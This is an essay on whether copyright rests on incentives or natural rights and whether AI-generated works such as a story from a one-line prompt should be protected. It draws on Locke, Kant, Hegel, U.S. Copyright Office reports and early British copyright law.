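# Copyright as an incentive or a natural right, and whether AI-generated works should receive it

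## Two justifications for copyright and the question AI raises

Copyright is a legal right that lets the author of a creative work control who may copy, adapt and distribute it. It covers novels, songs, paintings, photographs, films, software and much else. People defend it on two main grounds. Some say it gives authors a financial incentive to make and publish works that the public wants and might otherwise not get. Others say authors have a moral claim to control what they have made, whether or not the public gains from it. Both arguments support copyright in an ordinary novel, since the novelist worked on the book and hoped to earn from it. AI systems now produce text, images, music and code with very little help from a person, and it is much less clear how either argument applies to the result.

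Suppose a novelist spends three years writing a book. Someone else asks a chatbot, in one line, for a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter, and a minute later has one that readers consider about as good as the novel. The novelist owns a copyright in the book, but people disagree about whether anyone should own one in the lighthouse story.

### What copyright gives, to whom and for how long

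The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* lists the owner's exclusive rights under American law: to reproduce the work, to prepare new works based on it, to distribute copies, and to perform or display it in public. A publisher who wants to print the novel needs the novelist's permission, and so does a studio that wants to film it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* points out that she can sell each right separately. Many countries add moral rights, which let an author insist on being named and object to distortion of the work. The author often cannot sell these rights.

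Copyright arises automatically once an author sets down an original work in some lasting form, though the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement. A work is original if the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Titles, short phrases and bare lists of ingredients do not meet this standard.

The author is normally the first owner of a copyright, but when an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer owns it. Copyrights can also pass to others by contract or by will. The owner may therefore be a company rather than the person who wrote the work.

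In the United States, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If the novelist publishes at forty and dies at eighty-five, her book stays protected for 115 years. Works that belong to an employer are protected for 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. *Copyright basics*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office, gives the international minimum as life plus 50 years. When protection ends, the work enters the public domain, where anyone may copy and adapt it without permission.

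Copyright has limits even during its term. A reviewer may quote from the novel, and someone who has bought a copy may resell it. The most important limit is that copyright covers expression, not ideas, so another writer can take the novel's premise and write a different book from it. This limit matters for AI because a one-line prompt looks more like a premise than a story.

Copyright is easy to confuse with patents and contracts. A patent covers an invention, usually for 20 years, and binds even someone who comes up with the same invention independently, whereas copyright does not stop someone who arrives at similar words without copying. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Field's *When Easy Cases Make Bad Law* discusses a 1996 American ruling, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, in which the court contrasted contracts with copyright, "a right against the world." If the novelist shows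 her manuscript to a friend who has promised to keep it private, and the friend's lodger posts it online, the lodger has broken no promise to her but has infringed her copyright.

Plagiarism means passing off someone else's words or ideas as one's own, and is punished mostly by schools, journals and employers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person who restates Einstein's theory in new words without credit may be plagiarising but infringes no copyright. Conversely, a bookseller who prints pirate copies of the novel with the novelist's name on the cover infringes copyright without plagiarising. A student who hands in the lighthouse story as their own work may break the school's rules even if nobody owns the story.

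### Why works are easy to copy and easy to share

Two people in different cities cannot read the same printed copy of a novel at once, but a million people can read its text at the same time without using it up. Philosophers and economists call goods like the text non-rivalrous. Jefferson's 1813 letter, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, compares sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another, because the second person gains light and the first loses none. Jefferson was writing about ideas, which copyright does not protect, but the comparison applies equally to the words of a novel.

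Jefferson also observed that once an idea is divulged, everyone has it and nobody can give it back. Published text is nearly as hard to control, and another digital copy costs almost nothing.

Because copying is cheap, a rival could sell the novel for little more than the cost of printing it, without having spent three years writing it. The novelist might then never recover her fixed cost, which is the cost of making the first copy. That is a reason to restrict copying. But when a price keeps out a reader who would have enjoyed the book, that reader loses something that would have cost almost nothing to provide, which is a reason to leave copying unrestricted.

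Some critics of intellectual property think that if a thing is non-rivalrous, meaning everyone can use it at once, there is a presumption that everyone should be free to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the philosopher Adam Moore's reply that bank records and private thoughts are non-rivalrous too, and hardly anyone believes the public is entitled to them. His reply shows that non-rivalry alone cannot settle the matter, but it gives less reason to treat a published novel, which its author wants people to read, like a bank record.

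The lighthouse story is as easy to copy as the novel, and just as many people can read it at once. The two differ in how they came to exist.

### Two views of what copyright is for

On the incentive view, copyright is justified only if it increases the creation and distribution of works enough to outweigh its burden on the public. This is the official American view. According to the USPTO, the law's main purpose is to get works created and distributed for the public's benefit, which it does by giving authors an economic reason to create. O'Callaghan (2023), in *Can Output Produced Autonomously by AI Systems Enjoy Copyright Protection*, distinguishes this incentive from a reward. On the incentive view, a novelist's income matters because it encourages her and other writers to write, whether or not she deserves it.

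Protection is then justified only if it would change people's behaviour for the better by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Legislatures have to judge this for kinds of work, since they cannot find out what each author would have done unpaid. Some novelists would write anyway. O'Callaghan mentions home videos and smartphone photographs as works whose makers plainly need no encouragement, yet copyright covers them too. Authors could also be paid through grants or prizes, so proof that writers need money would not quite be proof that they need copyright.

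On the incentive view, the case for protecting the lighthouse story depends on whether people would type fewer prompts, publish fewer of the results or build worse models without protection. It also depends on how protection would affect everyone else. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) records a warning from the Authors Guild, which represents writers, that protecting machine output would encourage a flood of it and weaken human authors' incentives. Other commenters told the Office that protection would bring more works and so more progress in culture and knowledge. Both claims are predictions about how people would behave, and either could be wrong.

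On the natural-rights view, authors have a moral claim to control their works that exists before the law and does not depend on good effects. Copyright statutes only recognise it. The labour version of this view, which goes back to John Locke, holds that people are entitled to the fruits of their work. The personality version, which draws on Kant and Hegel, treats a work as an extension of the person who made it. *Why Intellectual Property Rights?*, an essay on the website Law & Liberty, defends the labour version but concedes that the utilitarian (incentive) view now dominates.

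On the natural-right view, copyright depends on whether someone has earned the work or expressed something in it. The novelist clearly has, and that would still be true if they were rich and would have written the book without being paid. It is less clear who has done so for the lighthouse story, because the obvious candidate typed only one line.

The two views can also disagree about human works. The incentive view offers little reason to protect a private diary written with no thought of publication, though few things express a person more fully. It offers more reason to protect a customer list, which may be costly to compile and useful to have. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia cites such a list as showing no trace of its maker's personality. Someone who holds the labour version of the natural-right view might still say that the compiler had earned a right to it.

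### AI-generated and AI-assisted works

An AI-generated work is text, image, music or code in which an AI system, rather than a person, determined the expression. An AI-assisted work is one that a person made with AI tools, determining enough of the expression to count as its author. The lighthouse story is AI-generated because the person supplied only a subject, and the model supplied the plot, the sentences and the ending. Typing the same prompt again could well produce a different story.

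Abraham Kaminstein, then the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, drew this distinction in 1965. He wrote that the crucial question was whether a work was basically human, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine had actually conceived and carried out its literary, artistic or musical elements. The Office still reasons this way. Under its 2025 report, a work made with AI assistance can still receive copyright and wholly AI-generated material cannot, but many works fall somewhere in between.

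Most real cases probably fall in that middle. The novelist might run a spelling checker over her manuscript, and nobody would question her authorship. She might ask a chatbot for ten ways to end a chapter and then write one of her own. She might have it draft the chapter and rewrite most of the sentences, or only a few. Or she might write a detailed outline, let the model produce all the prose and publish it unchanged. She determines a little less of the expression at each step, and it isn't obvious at which step she stops being the author.

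Catanzaro, writing in a New York University law journal, makes this point by asking where the line falls between a spelling checker, a writing aid such as Grammarly and ChatGPT, and whether an image becomes the user's own after more than 600 prompts. The line is hard to draw in the middle of this range, but the story from a one-line prompt is near the far end, so it is a useful test. If there is a case for protecting that story, there is also one for protecting nearly everything made with less help from AI.

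A single work can contain both human-authored and AI-generated material. By January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of such works, with each registration covering only the human author's contribution.

### Who would own the AI story

There are four possible answers: the AI system, its user, its developer, or nobody.

An AI system could own a copyright only if the law allowed software to hold property. Google, among others, told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI systems need no incentive to create. Dallas Joder, an individual commenter, said that a self-aware AI might someday respond to incentives as people do, and that it should then keep the profits from its creativity.

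The user asked for the story and chose to keep it, which is a small contribution if they typed only one line. The contribution grows as they specify, select and revise, until the work is AI-assisted and the user is its author.

The developer built the model, often at great expense, and without it there would be no story. But the developer's staff had never heard of this lighthouse keeper, and a company whose model answers millions of prompts would own millions of works that none of its employees had read. Developers also may not want such a right. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Office that the hope of owning outputs drives little or no innovation in the field. This is one company's testimony, but its staff work in that field.

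If nobody owns the story, it is in the public domain. The user may still print and sell it, but cannot stop anyone else from doing the same. The user and the developer can agree by contract which of them gets any rights that exist, but their agreement does not bind a stranger who copies the text.

Ownership is separate from authorship. An employer can own what an employee wrote, and a legislature could likewise give someone rights in the lighthouse story without treating that person, or the machine, as its author. In 2026, India's copyright office similarly separated authorship from eligibility for copyright. Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the office rejected an application naming an AI system called DABUS as the author, but accepted that an AI-generated work can receive copyright.

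### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can test whether a position is coherent. For example, someone who says that labour earns ownership has to say how much labour is needed, and whether typing a one-line prompt is enough. But philosophical argument cannot establish how many books would go unwritten without copyright.

Legal texts and rulings show what purposes lawmakers and judges have given copyright. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights in order to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts," which is an incentive justification. The clause is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but it doesn't show whether copyright has achieved it.

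Judging copyright's effects requires data, and good data are hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2012 study, based on interviews with 31 chief executives about the court ruling against the music-sharing service Napster, as a step forward but still anecdotal. Better evidence can come from comparisons of places or periods with different copyright rules, controlled experiments, the records of countries that already protect works with no human author, and markets where people sell AI output today. Economists can also use models to work out what would follow from particular assumptions about creators' costs and customers' demand, though the conclusions are only as good as those assumptions.

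Surveys can establish whom the public regards as an author, though the public may be mistaken. Data on creative output bear almost entirely on the incentive view. A believer in natural rights could accept a finding that copyright had never led to a single extra novel and still hold that a novelist owns her book.

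## Philosophical arguments about who could have a natural right in an AI-generated work

The natural-rights view depends on philosophical argument, most of which goes back to John Locke, Immanuel Kant and G. W. F. Hegel. Locke thought that people come to own things by labouring on them. Kant thought of a book as its author speaking to the public. Hegel thought that people put their will into the things they own. Labour, speech or will might connect the lighthouse story to the user who typed the prompt, the developer who trained the model, the people whose writing the developer used for training, or the AI system itself.

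### Locke's argument from labour

In Book II of *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke starts from the premise that God gave the earth to everyone in common, so at first nobody had a private claim to any part of it. But an apple can feed someone only if that person eats it, so there must be some way for it to become theirs. Locke argues that everyone owns their own person, and therefore "the labour of his body, and the work of his hands." Someone who gathers acorns joins that labour to something common, and nobody else can then take the acorns without taking the labour too. The gatherer doesn't need everyone's consent, since people would have starved waiting for it. But the gatherer must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Locke also objected to people taking more than they could use before it spoiled.

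Locke's argument for owning the acorns one gathers needs extra premises to cover novels. *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (Hughes, 1988) lists three: producing ideas takes labour, removing an idea from the common stock does not much devalue the stock, and owning ideas wastes nothing. Locke's proviso that enough and as good be left for others is easier to meet for novels than for land, because a novelist who writes about a lighthouse does not stop others from writing about lighthouses.

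Locke never extended his theory of property to books. Chatterjee (2022), in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons*, points to a 1694 memorandum in which Locke objected to exclusive rights in books that had been in print for fifty years, but did not connect the issue to his account of property. The Lockean defence of copyright therefore comes from later writers who drew on his theory.

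They have also disagreed about what counts as labour. Hughes separates two readings. On the "avoidance" reading, labour is work that people would rather avoid, and ownership compensates them for doing it. On the "value-added" reading, people deserve a reward for producing something of value to others, whether or not the work was unpleasant. A novelist who spends three years on a good book qualifies on both readings.

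### How much labour a one-line prompt contains

The user who typed one line about a lighthouse keeper spent seconds on it and probably enjoyed it, so on the avoidance reading there is almost nothing to compensate. Hughes remarks that a society in which "ideas come to people as manna from heaven" could not use Locke to justify owning those ideas, and this user got the story with almost as little effort.

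The user could reply that Locke set no minimum amount of labour. He thought acorns belonged to the gatherer as soon as they were picked up, which takes about as much effort as typing a sentence. But the gatherer claims only those acorns, which only one person can eat. Copyright in the story would let the user stop everyone else from copying the words, perhaps for more than a century. A few seconds' effort may well support a right to keep and read one's own copy, which nobody disputes, but it is much harder to see how it supports a right to stop others from copying.

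On the value-added reading, what someone deserves presumably depends on what would be missing without them. Readers enjoy the story about as much as the novel, which makes this reading look more generous to the user, but anybody could have got a comparable story by typing a similar line. This user chose the subject and decided to keep the result, and would have contributed more by generating fifty stories and picking the best.

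Hughes's account of why copyright protects expression weakens the user's claim. He divides creative work into having an idea and executing it. William Faulkner's novels *Sartoris* and *Absalom, Absalom!* share the idea of a saga about a Southern family but differ in execution. Hughes says that ideas sometimes come without effort, whereas execution always seems to involve labour. He suggests that this helps explain why the law protects expression but not ideas. The user of a chatbot had the idea but did none of the execution, so on this account they can claim only the idea, which copyright doesn't protect.

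A counterexample is Abraham Zapruder's film of the assassination of President Kennedy, which Hughes discusses as a work with no original idea behind it. Most people standing there with a camera would have filmed the same thing, but a court still recognised a copyright, so a work can qualify with little effort and no clever premise. Zapruder did, however, determine what is in the frame by choosing where to stand and where to point the camera, whereas the user who typed a one-line prompt determined none of the story's sentences.

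A passage in Locke might support users who claim a natural right in AI-generated work. He counts "the turfs my servant has cut" and the grass his horse has bitten among his own property. If the model is the user's servant or horse, its work belongs to the user. But the model could instead be the servant of the developer, who owns it and may own the computers it runs on, while the user pays a subscription and gives the instruction. Locke took the relationship between master and servant as given, so his example doesn't settle which of them is the master.

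Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, compares the user of an AI system to a client who commissions a painting. The client supplies a concept and some constraints, and someone else makes the expressive choices. Elmahjub thinks this holds even for users who put in much effort, because they steer a probabilistic system rather than fix the expression themselves. Their labour would earn them rights in the prompts they wrote and in any separate changes they made afterwards, but not in the rest of the work.

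That is convincing for the one-line prompt, but less so as a reading of Locke when someone spends two weeks refining an image through 600 prompts. That person has worked as hard as many photographers, and Locke asks whether somebody laboured; he doesn't require the labour to fix every detail of the product. Elmahjub needs a further premise, that only labour on the expression counts. He supports it with an American ruling that effort without creativity earns no copyright, which is good evidence about American law but doesn't show that the premise follows from Locke.

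### The developer and the authors of the training data

Developers have laboured far more than users who type a one-line prompt, often at enormous expense, but their labour went into the model. Hughes's discussion of computer languages offers a useful comparison. Designing a new language is harder than writing a program in one, and it makes many new programs possible. Hughes treats the language as an addition to the common stock that lets other people create their own property, and nobody supposes that its designer owns every program written in it.

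The comparison isn't exact, because programmers write their programs and nobody wrote the lighthouse story. A developer could therefore argue that it owns the story its model produced, as an orchard's owner owns the apples. But an owner who charges visitors to pick apples has sold those apples. Owning an orchard also doesn't give anyone the right to stop other people from growing identical apples, which is closer to what a right against copying would do.

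A developer has a stronger claim to an AI-generated work if its staff specified the expression themselves. In the 1970s Harold Cohen began building AARON, a set of programs that made drawings, and he eventually gave it nearly 4,000 rules for drawing a human head. The faces it drew reflect his labour because he had worked out details such as where the nose should go. The developer of a modern language model trains it on other people's text and makes no such decisions about the content of a particular output.

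The people who wrote the model's training text have a better claim than the user or the developer in one respect, because they laboured on expression and the model could not write without their work. But each of them contributed only a tiny, untraceable part of the lighthouse story.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains an objection to Locke that fits this case well. Nozick asks whether someone who pours their can of tomato juice into the sea, where it spreads evenly, comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. He suggests that mixing what you own with what you don't own might be a way of losing the first rather than gaining the second. Locke's defenders usually reply that labour is purposeful activity that makes a thing more useful, whereas the juice does nothing for the sea. That reply works for the novelist, who turns blank pages into something people want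 to read.

The juice analogy also applies in part to writers whose work was used as training data. Their writing did make the model more useful, but the developer poured the juice, in many cases without asking. Someone who pours your juice into the sea may owe you for the juice even though you have no claim to the sea. This suggests that if these writers have a natural right to anything, it is to payment or a say when developers train on their work, and not to a share in every story the model produces. Elmahjub reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that copyright in the output would give the user a windfall and pay nothing to the people whose work trained the model. He prefers licensing schemes or levies aimed at the training.

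The argument that writers have a natural right in the output of an AI trained on their work might also apply to human writers. A novelist learns to write by reading hundreds of other novels, but few people think their authors own part of hers.

### Kant's view of a book as speech

In his 1785 essay *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books*, Kant objects to unauthorised printing because it makes the author speak against their will, not because it steals the author's property. He argues that in a book the author addresses the public and the publisher only delivers the speech, so a book can be printed only in the author's name. Anyone who conducts another person's business in that person's name and against their will, as a pirate printer does, owes them or their authorised agent the profits and compensation for any loss. The buyer of a book owns that copy outright and may burn it in front of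 the author, but owning it does not give the buyer the right to make the author speak by reprinting it.

Kant's argument covers less than modern copyright does. He thought anyone could copy drawings and sculptures and sell the copies, because he considered these works things rather than speeches. He also allowed unauthorised translations, and reworked versions published under the reviser's own name. His account would not protect a picture, whether a person or an AI made it.

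The lighthouse story is at least a text. The developer isn't speaking in it, since nobody at the company has read it. The user didn't choose its words but might adopt them, as a politician adopts a speechwriter's draft by delivering it. Kant stresses that the author must answer for what the publisher prints, and a user who publishes the story under their own name does answer for it. A stranger who then reprints it under the user's name is making the user speak without permission.

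Suppose the stranger instead removes the name and publishes the same words as their own. If a novelist had written the text, Kant would object that it is still the novelist's speech. But the machine's text became the user's speech only because the user adopted it, and the stranger can adopt it too. Adoption therefore seems to support a user's right not to have words attributed to them without their consent, but not an exclusive right to the text.

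Abraham Drassinower developed a modern version of this position in *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015). He argues that a work is an act of communication and that infringement is wrong because it forces the author to speak. He can therefore answer the objection that copyright gives one person a monopoly over certain words, since someone who independently writes the same sentences is speaking for themselves and wrongs nobody. His theory also makes copyright in AI-generated works harder to justify, because if no person is communicating, copying forces nobody to speak. Elmahjub cites Carys Craig and Ian Kerr, who call the idea of an AI author a "category mistake" for much the same reason.

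### Hegel, Hughes and the expression of personality

In Hughes's reading of Hegel, a person's will is always trying to make itself real in the outside world, and property is one way to do this. A person puts their will into an object by seizing it, shaping it or marking it as theirs. When other people respect the claim, they confirm that they recognise the owner as a person. People often put their will into an object through labour, but they don't have to. Hughes mentions a rock on his shelf that reminds him of days on the Corsican coast, which is connected to his life even though he never worked on it.

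Writing presents a special problem for this theory because someone who buys a copy of a book might seem free to print more. Hegel answers that the power to reproduce the work belongs to the author's general capacity for expression, which the author keeps when selling a copy. The buyer gets the copy in order to read it and take in its ideas.

The user has a somewhat stronger claim here than under Locke. Suppose they asked for the lighthouse story because their grandfather kept a lighthouse, and then read it at his funeral. The story now means a great deal to them, much as the rock does to Hughes. But Hughes's attachment gives him a claim to one rock, and it would be odd if it let him stop other visitors from collecting rocks on the same beach. Hegel lets an author control copies because the text is the author's own expression, and the user's later attachment to the story doesn't make it the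 user's expression.

Hughes accepts that works show their makers' personality to different degrees. A map of Tolkien's Middle-earth may show plenty and a road map of Ohio very little, because the Ohio mapmaker has fewer choices. Even a computer program can show some personality if there are ten equally efficient ways to write it and the programmer picks one. A user who generates ten stories and keeps one has made a similar choice, but it shows less personality because they didn't devise the options.

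The personality expressed in an AI-generated work may be that of an artist it imitates. Elmahjub begins with an art historian who asks an image generator for a lost sketch by the German artist Käthe Kollwitz, showing a mother who shelters her child from a "data storm." The result has Kollwitz's stark, anguished charcoal style. Any personality in the image seems to come more from Kollwitz than from the historian or the developer. Hughes calls a person's public persona the ideal property for a personality theory, because it derives so directly from who they are. A Hegelian might therefore want to protect living artists against imitation before giving any rights to prompt writers. That would be a large change, since copyright has never covered style and human artists imitate one another constantly.

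The personality theory also poses a difficulty for anyone who generates images in bulk to sell. Hughes notices a paradox in the theory, since willingness to sell something outright suggests that it no longer expresses the seller, which removes the reason for letting the seller control its future. The paradox applies to human artists too, but a painter had a personal stake in a canvas before selling it, whereas the owner of 100,000 generated images may never have looked at most of them.

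### If an AI system were a person

This section has so far treated the AI system as a tool. Some people think that such systems might one day have experiences or interests of their own, and a few think they might already. This would matter a great deal morally, but having interests is not enough to ground a copyright. Locke counted the grass his horse bit as his own property, although the horse had interests. A being that can suffer has a claim to decent treatment, but that does not give it a claim to control copies of a text.

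To own the story on natural-rights grounds, the system would have to be a person as these philosophers understood the term. Locke's person has a property in itself, Kant's author can answer for what they say, and Hegel's owner has a will that others recognise. If the system met these conditions, it would have a better claim than any of its human rivals, because it chose every sentence. The natural-rights view could then require us to protect its work even if protection produced no more stories and left readers much worse off. On the incentive view, we would still have to ask what protection achieved, including whether it made the system write differently.

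If an AI were a person, copyright would probably be among the smaller consequences. In his treatise, Locke describes a servant as a free man who sells his service for a time in return for wages. An AI person that had agreed to nothing and received no wages would not fit that description, so the developer could not claim its stories as Locke claimed the turfs his servant cut. Hegel, in a passage Hughes quotes, says that someone who gives up all their working time makes their personality another's property, and he condemns this as slavery. Anyone who believed that a chatbot was a person would have to object to a company owning it.

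Locke's proviso that appropriation must leave "enough, and as good" for others would also need rethinking. Hughes points out that it is easy to satisfy partly because human beings' limited capacities restrict how much anyone can appropriate. Those limits don't apply to a system that writes a million stories a day, so even a convinced Lockean might give an AI author weaker rights than a human one. It is also unclear, when the same model is running in thousands of conversations at once, whether the author would be the model or whether each conversation would be a separate author with its own right to refuse publication.

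Some scholars would recognise AI systems as authors. Elmahjub describes a proposal by Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman to do this while a legal surrogate holds the title. He also describes one by Salami to make autonomous systems full legal persons, so that whoever does the creative labour gets the right. Elmahjub objects that an AI system cannot bargain, license or testify, so its works would become orphan works, whose owners nobody can reach for permission. Infants can't do these things either, and guardians manage property for them, so the objection isn't decisive. A more basic problem is that a guardian needs someone to represent. If the system is not a person, it has no natural right to pass to the surrogate, and only good effects could justify giving the surrogate a copyright.

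### Objections to owning any intellectual work

These arguments assume that labour or expression can justify exclusive control of a text. Edwin Hettinger denied this in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989). He argued partly that intellectual works are non-rivalrous, a point C4SIF's *Hettinger v. Paine* (2022) sets out in Adam Moore's words. He also argued that writers and inventors depend so heavily on earlier thinkers that much of the value of their work is a social product. Labour might deserve some reward, but not necessarily everything the market will pay.

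Lynn Sharp Paine replied in 1991 that people have good reason to control whether and to whom they disclose their own thoughts. This argument is persuasive for a novelist's unpublished manuscript, but weaker for a published book and weaker still for the lighthouse story, which was never among the user's thoughts. Adam Mossoff, whose abstract appears in *Mossoff on Locke and Marx* (2012), says Hettinger attacked a straw man by turning Locke's theory into one about physical labour creating economic value in proportion to effort. If Mossoff is right, we can't dismiss the one-line user merely because their effort was small. We would need to work out what kind of activity Locke had in mind and whether prompting qualifies.

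Seana Shiffrin's 2001 objection is harder to answer. As Chatterjee explains it, Locke allowed people to take things out of common ownership only because they could not use them otherwise. An apple has to belong to someone before it can do anyone any good, but people can read a story that nobody owns, so Locke's reason for private ownership does not apply to stories. Shiffrin compares a new expression to a convenient new path up a mountain that everyone owns. The person who cut the path could fairly ask to be paid for the work, but we might balk at letting them close it whenever they liked.

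Chatterjee defends copyright with two replies. The first is that some works would not exist without copyright, and nobody can use a work that doesn't exist. This makes the Lockean argument depend on a factual claim about incentives, and that claim looks weak for a story generated within a minute of a request. Her main reply is that copyright takes nothing from the common stock. It leaves ideas and facts free, and it allows anyone who independently writes an identical novel to publish it. An author owns only the work she created. Chatterjee thinks Shiffrin's objection succeeds against patents, which do bind independent inventors. She also thinks Locke's theory is implausible as an account of physical property, so her defence is limited.

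The freedom of independent creators would also reduce the danger from copyright in AI output. If two users got the same lighthouse story from separate prompts, neither would infringe the other's right. Independence might be difficult to prove in practice, because a user seldom knows whether the model had trained on the earlier story. The greater problem is that Chatterjee's reply relies on an author who made the work. Peterson (2008) also answers Shiffrin by appealing to a strand of Locke's thought that says makers have rights to what they have made. Both replies defend the novelist's claim on the ground that the novelist made the work, which is the weakest ground for a user who wrote only a one-line prompt.

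Even those who accept a Lockean right may want to limit it. In a 1993 article that Chatterjee quotes, Wendy Gordon argued that creators should own original works only if this doesn't harm other people's equal ability to create and to draw on the existing culture. Under this condition, a claim to a very large stock of machine-made stories would be harder to justify than a claim to a single novel.

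### Whether copyright should rest on rights or evidence

Some critics think it is a mistake to defend intellectual property as a natural right at all. In *Faith-Based Intellectual Property*, Lemley (2015) argues that the evidence does not fully justify intellectual property in its current strong form, and that scholars who should have questioned the rights in response have begun to defend them as ends in themselves. He calls this faith because no evidence could count against it. He criticizes Robert Merges, among others, who wrote in *Justifying Intellectual Property* (2011) that his belief in the field had grown even as he came to doubt the empirical case for it.

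According to the blog post *Lemley on Faith-Based IP* (2015), the legal theorist Lawrence Solum replied that the charge depends on consequentialism, the view that only effects matter morally. If consequentialism is false, Lemley cannot fault people for relying on something other than effects. This seems right. Almost everyone thinks the case against slavery can be made without data on its economic effects, and they are not being irrational. But this doesn't show that copyright is the same kind of right as freedom from slavery, and anyone who says it is needs to give an argument.

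Merges tries to supply one. He bases intellectual property on Locke and Kant, and uses John Rawls's theory of justice to determine how far society may limit it for other people's sake. He also holds that a right should be roughly proportionate to what its holder contributed. He replied to Lemley by complaining of "utilitarian fundamentalism." Critics can challenge Merges's theory by showing that a premise is false or has absurd consequences, so "faith" is not quite the right word for it. His proportionality principle weighs against granting copyright to the one-line user, who would get an author's full rights for a few words. Lemley and Merges could therefore agree about the lighthouse story but disagree about whether the novelist should keep her copyright if copyright turned out to have no effect on what people write.

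Catanzaro would move copyright law towards natural rights. He argues that as the cost of machine-made work approaches zero, cheap substitutes will flood the market and the prospect of profit will matter less as a reason to protect authors. One of his examples is a music video with an AI-generated imitation of Kanye West, which took a week to make and cost $30. He proposes that copyright should concentrate on moral rights such as attribution, integrity and consent, which statutes and treaties already recognise to varying degrees. The lighthouse story would get no protection under this proposal because it has no author to hold those rights.

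His proposal fits the personality theory well and does not depend on copyright increasing output. But it would do little about the problem that prompted it. The novelist loses sales if readers buy AI-generated novels instead of hers, even if nobody has copied her words or left off her name. She may also need an income more than a right to object to distortion of her work. A rule requiring consent for training might help her more, but it would have to apply to AI developers as well as to people who republish her book.

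Elmahjub argued in a December 2025 paper that incentives, labour and personality all fail to justify copyright in raw output, meaning output that no person has edited or arranged. On incentives, he makes much the same points as Google and Hugging Face made to the U.S. Copyright Office. He rejects the labour and personality arguments because he thinks the model breaks the causal chain between a person's intention and the finished expression. The same prompt can produce very different results, and the user can't foresee which. He concludes that raw output should stay in the public domain, while people keep rights in whatever they add to it.

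He probably relies too heavily on chance. A potter cannot predict exactly how a glaze will run in the kiln, but still made the pot. If a chatbot gave the same lighthouse story every time, its user would have no better claim to it, because the user would still have written only one line. A person's claim depends on how much of the expression they determined, and unpredictability is at most a sign that they determined little.

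Elmahjub also assumes that copyright is a grant from the legislature and that anyone who wants more of it must prove the public benefit. Believers in natural rights reject that assumption, so they needn't accept his burden of proof. They can still accept his conclusion about the lighthouse story, because the user did almost none of the work. They have more reason to resist it for the image that took 600 prompts, since Locke's emphasis on labour favours the user there, although Kant's distinction between speeches and things doesn't support the user at all.

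## What legal texts and rulings say about copyright's purpose and non-human creators

Legislators and judges have argued about the purpose of copyright for more than three hundred years, usually because someone's income was at stake. In the early disputes, London booksellers wanted permanent rights to books, while their rivals wanted to reprint them. American judges still draw on the purposes that came out of those disputes, and one has used them to explain why a picture made by a machine cannot have a copyright.

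### British law from 1710 to 1842

Britain's Statute of Anne (1710) was the world's first copyright statute. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, the exclusive right to print it for fourteen years. If the author was still alive at the end, the right returned to them for another fourteen. Books already in print got a single term of twenty-one years. In the preamble, reproduced in Project Gutenberg's *The Statute of Anne* (2010), Parliament justified the Act by saying that unauthorised printing was ruining authors, owners and their families, and that the law should encourage "Learned Men to Compose and Write useful Books."

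The Bill began with a petition from the booksellers. *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (Deazley, 2008) reports that the first draft described books as their authors' "undoubted Property" and the product of their "Learning and Labour," and set no time limit. Members of Parliament removed that wording, limited the term and changed the title to refer to encouraging learning instead of securing property. Their removal of a natural-rights justification is better evidence of their purpose than the preamble alone.

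The Act also let anyone who thought a book too expensive complain to the Archbishop of Canterbury or other officials, who could order a lower price. This fits the incentive view, which counts the cost to readers against the right, but the provision was already in the draft that referred to undoubted property.

Deazley concludes that in the Statute of Anne, Parliament struck a bargain between authors, booksellers and readers. Other historians have seen the Act as a way to protect the big London publishers, or to break their monopoly. Deazley's reading best explains the changes of wording, but the drafting was too careless for single phrases to be strong evidence. For example, one clause was supposed to help people whose books the booksellers' clerk refused to register, but its literal wording gave the benefit to the clerk.

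When the statutory terms ran out, the booksellers argued that they had also bought from authors a perpetual right under the common law, which judges build up from past decisions. They won in a case about *The Seasons*, a poem by James Thomson, who had been dead for two decades, so the ruling benefited his bookseller. *Commentary on Millar v. Taylor (1769)* (Deazley, 2008) describes it as a decision for exclusive publishing rights in perpetuity. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, reasoned that it was just for an author to profit from his own ingenuity and labour, and that this principle was older than the statute and independent of it.

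Five years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ended perpetual copyright in *Donaldson v. Becket* (1774), a dispute over the same poem. The peers first asked the common-law judges for advice. On the traditional account, ten of the eleven judges who answered thought that authors had a right at common law, but six of them thought the Statute of Anne had taken it away. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)*, argues that the record of one judge's opinion is wrong. By his count, four judges denied that the common law included such a right, while six thought it did and that the right had survived the statute. The advice did not bind the peers, and four of the five who spoke rejected the common-law right. Lord Camden warned that booksellers with perpetual copyright would charge whatever their avarice suggested.

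Lawyers still disagree about what the House decided. If the statute extinguished an existing right, Parliament overrode something that authors were owed. If no such right had existed, which is Deazley's view, Parliament created copyright. On either reading, Parliament could limit copyright for the public's benefit. In 1775 it also extended copyright for the public's benefit, giving Oxford and Cambridge perpetual rights in books that authors had donated to them. The universities had not written these books, but Parliament wanted them to have the money for education, and it provided that they would lose the privilege if they sold the rights.

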